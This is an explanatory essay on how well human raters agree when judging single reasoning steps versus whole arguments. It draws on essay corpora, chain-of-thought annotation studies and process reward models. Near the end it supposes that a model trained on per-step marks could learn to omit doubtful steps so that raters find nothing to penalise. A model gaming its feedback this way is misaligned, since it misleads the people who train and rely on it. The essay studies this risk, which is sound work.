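Taking an inference out of its text removes context. "It was due in half an hour before dinner, so he will be late" is a bad argument on its own, because the delay is mentioned in the previous sentence. Raters who see only the inference may disagree about whether to assume a delay, while those who read the full text know there was one. Errors can also cancel out in an overall score, as when a rater is too harsh on one inference and too generous on another.

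### When every step has to hold

The effect of combining judgments depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose two raters each call 90% of steps sound, and their kappa is 0.50. Chance agreement is 0.82, so their raw agreement is 0.82 + 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.91. Both accept 85.5% of the steps, both reject 5.5%, and they disagree on the other 9%.

Suppose that an argument has five steps and passes only if all five are sound. If the verdicts on different steps are independent, each rater passes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of arguments. Both raters pass 0.855⁵, or 46%, and both fail 28%, so raw agreement falls to about 73%. Chance agreement also falls, to 0.516, so kappa is (0.733 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.45.

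| Steps in the argument | Arguments each rater passes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 59% | 73% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 12% | 84% | 0.27 |

Raw agreement is much lower for five-step arguments than for single steps, but kappa is only slightly lower. With 20 steps, raw agreement is higher again because both raters reject nearly every argument, while kappa keeps falling.

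Verdicts on different steps are rarely independent. If a rater who accepts one step always accepts the other four, the verdict on the argument is the same as the verdict on any single step, and the two figures stay at 91% and 0.50. Most real arguments probably fall between this case and full independence.

Two raters can also agree that an argument fails but disagree about why. In the five-step example, they reject entirely different steps in about 11% of the arguments that both raters fail, so a writer who asked them what to fix would get two different answers.

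### When scores are averaged

Suppose instead that each rater scores all five steps and averages the scores. If two raters' scores for a single step correlate at 0.50, each score can be treated as the step's true quality plus the rater's own error, both with a variance of 1. Suppose too that the true qualities of steps in the same argument correlate at 0.50, because someone who reasons well at one step tends to reason well at the next.

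The average of k quantities, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of c with each of the others, has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)c) / k. The average of the five true qualities has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. If the errors are independent, the average of a rater's five errors has a variance of 1/5 = 0.2. The two raters' averages therefore correlate at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, compared with 0.50 for a single step.

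A halo effect can remove this gain. If a rater dislikes an argument's tone and marks every step down for it, averaging the steps doesn't cancel that error. When a rater's errors on different steps also correlate at 0.50, the average error has a variance of 0.6 too, and the correlation between raters is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.50.

| Correlation of true quality between steps | Correlation of a rater's errors between steps | Correlation between two raters' averages |
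|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In this example, averaging raises agreement only if true quality is more consistent from step to step than a rater's errors are. If good and bad steps are distributed randomly across arguments, averaging reduces differences in quality as much as it reduces errors.

There is some evidence that averaging improves agreement, though it comes from ratings of summaries, not arguments. *LongEval* (2023) found that raters agreed more about whether a long summary was faithful to its source when their judgments of each unit, such as a sentence, were averaged than when they rated the summary as a whole. However, this is agreement between averages of many judgments, so it doesn't show that people agree more about any one sentence.

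Averaging also changes what the score measures. An argument with four perfect steps and one worthless one gets a high average, but if each step depends on the one before, its conclusion has no support. An average better suits a text with several independent reasons. Raters who give an overall score directly may average the steps, judge by the weakest one, or do neither. They can still agree more on the overall score than on its components. Cooper and colleagues' raters, for example, differed widely on the strength of the approval-voting critique but hardly at all on its overall quality.

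### Links and quality in school essays

Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on both parts of essays and the same essays as a whole in *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*. Their corpus contains 1,320 German essays by fifth- and ninth-graders on three tasks, such as deciding who was to blame for a bicycle accident. To test agreement, annotators with expertise in language education worked independently on 120 of the essays.

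Three annotators marked each essay's structure, from its broad sections down to the links between statements. Two of them then scored its quality from 1 to 4 in half-point steps.

| What the annotators judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which part is the introduction, the body or the conclusion? | 0.89 |
| Which passages argue for or against the essay's thesis? | 0.86 |
| Which statements are claims, premises and so on? | 0.81 |
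| What is each passage doing, such as describing or conceding? | 0.74 |
| Does one statement support or attack another? | 0.58 |
| How good is the essay overall? | 0.95 |

Raters agreed far more about the quality of a whole essay than about a single link. But for the links, like Stab and Gurevych's annotators, they marked only what the student offered as a reason, without judging whether it was a good one.

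Several other differences favour the overall score. Stahl and colleagues compared links only between statements that at least two annotators had marked in nearly the same place, but an annotator could still miss a link by dividing the text differently. For the quality ratings, they chose the two of the three annotators whose structural annotations were most reliable. They acknowledge that having already annotated argumentative structure together may have influenced how these two saw the essays.

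The researchers also calculated alpha differently for the two judgments. For links, they calculated it within each essay and averaged the results, but for quality they calculated it across all 120 essays, so large differences between essays raise it. The mix of fifth- and ninth-graders probably created such differences, since most raters can tell a weak fifth-grade essay from a strong ninth-grade one.

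The corpus is therefore good evidence that trained raters can agree closely on the quality of short school essays, but it does little to show that they would agree less about whether a particular reason is sufficient.

### Steps in a model's written reasoning

Before answering a difficult question, a language model often writes out its reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought. Chains of thought suit the comparison because the model usually puts each step in its own sentence or numbered line, so raters don't have to find the steps themselves.

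Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, had people judge both the single inferences and the whole argument in 2,598 responses. The responses came from three models answering questions that require combining facts from several passages. One model had to name the film with the older director. Its steps were all sound and established that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was older than the director of *Please Give*, but the model answered *Please Give*.

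Two annotators judged each response independently. They assessed the steps first, then whether the reasoning addressed the question. They then saw the model's answer for the first time and judged whether the steps established it.

| What the annotators judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Do the passages and earlier steps support this step? | 0.73 |
| Does the reasoning pursue what the question asks? | 0.74 |
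| Do the steps, taken as premises, establish the answer? | 0.80 |

Here the same people judged the same material, always with yes-or-no answers, and they agreed no more on single steps than on the two wider questions. But neither wider question measures how good the reasoning is as a whole. The last one resembles a question about a single inference, because annotators take the steps as given and judge whether one conclusion follows. They can answer yes even if half the steps are false.

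The verdicts at the two levels often differed. Of the 2,598 responses, 145 had only sound steps but failed one of the two wider questions, and 371 passed both despite an unsound step. Treating "all steps are sound" and "the whole is sufficient" as two raters' verdicts gives a kappa of only about 0.29. Researchers therefore can't rely on judgments of an argument's steps, however reliable, to tell whether it works as a whole.

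Agreement on steps was lower in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). Five people judged each step of 1,226 answers. They checked whether steps that state a fact matched passages from Wikipedia, and whether steps that draw a conclusion followed from the earlier ones. They had to judge the conclusions as if the stated facts were true, so if an answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, the step "Texas has a bigger population" counts as logically correct even though the Texas figure is wrong. Alpha was 0.49 for the factual steps and 0.46 for the logical ones.

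Jacovi and colleagues based their verdict on each chain entirely on its steps, counting the chain as correct only if every step was. Disputes over steps accumulate under this rule. No three of the five raters gave the same label on about 6% of the factual and logical judgments, but 18% of the answers contained at least one such judgment. These answers were slightly longer, averaging 3.8 steps compared with 3.4 for the rest. The paper prints the first average as 5.1, which doesn't match its own totals.

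Some of the 52 disputed logical steps had several possible causes of disagreement. An invalid inference in an earlier step complicated 29% of the 52, and an unclear reference or standard complicated 31%. Raters who focus on one step still have to deal with problems elsewhere in the argument.

Someone who sees only one step of an argument cannot notice that another is missing. In *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), five experts rated the overall quality of reasoning chains from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about errors. They found a missing step in 396 of 965 chains, and this was the most common fault in each of the five collections they examined. The experts needed about two and a half minutes per chain. Golovneva and colleagues had found it hard to get accurate annotations from anonymous crowd workers, even when paying them more than $30 an hour on average.

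### Factual, mathematical and informal steps

Most of this evidence concerns steps that raters can check against a source. Raters have little room to disagree about a step that repeats a director's birth year from a passage, but they have more room when deciding whether one damaged reef is enough to show that tourism harms natural habitats.

Researchers often remove contestable cases before they collect judgments of reasoning. Chu and colleagues, for example, had two people check 1,300 questions and kept only the 866 for which the evidence supported a unique answer. Of the 434 they excluded, 155 were ambiguous or badly posed. The two people agreed on whether a question qualified only 91% of the time, with an alpha of 0.78. The same filter would exclude most arguments in philosophy or everyday debate.

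*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of model reasoning with labels for each step, comes closer to informal argument because some of its questions come from exams that test reasoning about short arguments, including those for law and business schools. One of the errors it lists is a conclusion stronger than its premises support, which is close to a failure of sufficiency. Two pairs of trained annotators each judged about half of the 2,044 steps. Kappa was 0.82 for whether the source text supported a step and 0.75 for the type of error.

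These are high values, especially since the researchers had deliberately chosen chains on which three language models disagreed. But they had first dropped 65% of the questions from one exam collection and 52% from another, because those questions couldn't be answered from the passage alone. Many questions in these collections ask which new fact would weaken an argument, which takes the kind of judgment that informal arguments require. The kappas also combine the exam questions with questions about facts in Wikipedia, so they don't show how well people agreed on the exam questions alone.

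Legal reasoning has more room for interpretation, but there is little evidence on how much raters agree about it. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), three people used 11 written guidelines to annotate the same ten chains, and kappa for the three pairs ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. Because there were only ten chains, all from one model, the result may not hold for other legal arguments.

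Mathematical steps are not always easy to judge either. Jacovi and colleagues included estimation questions such as "How much water does a school use in a week?" A calculation or unit problem complicated 42% of the disputed logical steps, more than any other cause. Raters can check that 500 pupils times 10 litres is 5,000 litres, but they can reasonably disagree about whether 10 litres per pupil is a good guess.

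One of Golovneva and colleagues' examples is an informal inference. Shelley, who lives in Virginia, is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish" and goes home on Tuesday. Asked whether she will probably be near the Pacific Ocean this weekend, a model answered no, partly because the market "could be anywhere in the world". A rater who recognises Seattle's Pike Place Market will find this step weak, while one who doesn't may find it sensible. Shortening the text from five steps to one would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from what the raters know.

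### Why the studies are hard to compare

Agreement on single steps differs more from study to study than agreement on steps and wholes differs within Chu and colleagues' data.

| Study | What people judged about a step | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether it follows from earlier steps | Five per answer, from a pool of 13 | Alpha 0.46 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a passage supports it | Five per answer, from a pool of 13 | Alpha 0.49 |
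| Chu and colleagues | Whether the passages and earlier steps support it | Two per response, from a group of six | Alpha 0.73 |
| Pham and colleagues | Whether the source text supports it | Two fixed pairs | Kappa 0.82 |

Whether people appear to agree more about single steps or whole arguments depends on which figures are compared. The 0.82 for single steps is far higher than an alpha of 0.44 for the overall quality of debate posts, but the 0.46 is far lower than the 0.95 for school essays. At least four differences could produce either result.

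Raters apply different criteria when they are asked whether there is a link, whether a step is true to the passage, or whether a reason is enough. Even Stab and Gurevych, who asked about sufficiency, had raters judge whole paragraphs rather than single inferences.

Raters can appear to agree less about single steps than about whole arguments because researchers tend to ask yes-or-no questions about steps and collect scores for whole arguments. Suppose two raters' impressions follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.75 at both levels. If they score whole arguments, their scores correlate at 0.75. If they say only whether each step is better or worse than average, kappa is about 0.54, even though their impressions agree equally well at both levels.

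In the part of Jacovi and colleagues' data with adequate agreement, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. An uneven split like this tends to lower alpha, while the wide range of quality in the school essays tends to raise it.

If raters are better trained to judge single inferences than whole arguments, or the reverse, the effect of training can easily be mistaken for a difference between the two tasks. Stahl and colleagues revised their guidelines after all the annotators had worked on the same 30 essays and discussed them. Pham and colleagues trained their annotators on the types of error.

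Another problem arises when the same people judge both the single inferences and the whole argument, as in Chu and colleagues' study. After examining every step, they will probably use those judgments to reach a verdict on the whole. This may be a good way to assess an argument, but it doesn't show how well people would agree if they judged only the whole.

A cleaner test would start with informal arguments in which the inferences are already marked. Researchers would randomly assign raters to judge a single inference alone, the same inference within the full text, or the full argument. All raters would answer the same question about sufficiency on the same scale. Comparing the first two groups would show how context affects agreement, and comparing the last two would show how judging more inferences at once affects it. The range of quality would still differ between inferences and arguments,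 so the researchers would also need to report how often raters doing the same task disagree by a given amount.

The evidence so far does not show that people generally agree more about single inferences than about whole arguments. In the two studies that measured both on the same texts, agreement on the parts was lower in one and about the same in the other. But one study asked about links and the other about factual reasoning, so neither establishes how well people agree on whether an informal inference's premises give enough support for its conclusion.

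### Step-by-step feedback for training models

This question matters to developers who train language models on human judgments. They can reward a model for its final answer or for each step of its reasoning. To reward steps, they have people mark individual steps as good or bad, and usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict these marks. Developers then use its predictions to reward the first model during training.

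The main reason for doing this is that a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. The researchers chose difficult chains, so the usual share may differ, but rewarding only correct answers would reinforce the unsupported steps in any chain that still reached the right answer.

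Informal arguments seldom have a correct answer to check, so the alternative to judging each step is an overall human rating. Step-by-step feedback can be more useful than an overall rating, even if people agree no better about steps than about whole arguments, because it shows which step to change. For example, a failing mark for a five-step argument doesn't show that the problem is in the fourth step.

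However, marks against individual steps can be unreliable. In the example with a kappa of 0.50, when one rater rejects a step, the other rejects it only 55% of the time. If a developer used a single rater's marks, the other rater would disagree with nearly half of the penalties. Random mistakes matter less when a model learns from many thousands of marks, but the model will learn any mistake that raters share, such as rejecting a single example as evidence even when one is enough.

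Having several people judge each step makes the scores more reliable but takes more work. Three raters make 15 judgments to cover a five-step argument, compared with three if each gives one overall score. For texts that people have written, the raters would also have to agree on where each step begins and ends.

Developers can't avoid this cost simply by reusing process reward models from mathematics. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models transferred poorly to reasoning in ordinary language, where errors concern meaning and are often ambiguous. They found that adding a signal for whether each step is faithful to the source improved accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning, but their tasks came with source texts to check the steps against.

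Feedback on individual steps alone can also miss flaws in the whole argument. Chu and colleagues tested three automatic checkers that compare a response with the evidence, each set to flag at most 5% of good responses. At best, they caught 41% of the responses with an unsound step, but only 11% of those that had sound steps and failed as a whole. Two other checkers, which looked at whether the reasoning addressed the question and whether it established the answer, each caught about 42% of this second group.

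Chu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to imitate good examples. The share of responses with only sound steps rose, but the share that had sound steps and still failed as a whole also rose, from 5.4% to more than 10%. They then developed a method that separately trains three connections: from a piece of evidence to the step it affects, from the question to the reasoning, and from the reasoning to the answer. The method changes the first item in a pair and rewards the model for changing the second to match. With this method, 6.2% of responses had sound steps but failed as a whole, and 89% succeeded at both levels, up from about 70% before any training.

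These results do not show how well human feedback would work, because a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped build the training examples and judged most of the results. It could have missed the same faults in both roles. The questions also had known answers, which made it possible to build examples where changing one fact requires a different conclusion.

With informal arguments, a model trained only on marks for individual steps might learn to leave out the doubtful ones. It could argue that sales rose during a car-free weekend, that shoppers enjoyed the quiet, and that the street should therefore close to cars permanently, without claiming that the effect would last. A rater who sees only the first two statements has nothing to object to. To penalise the omission, someone has to judge whether the stated reasons are together enough to support the conclusion, and raters who agree on every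 step can still disagree about that.
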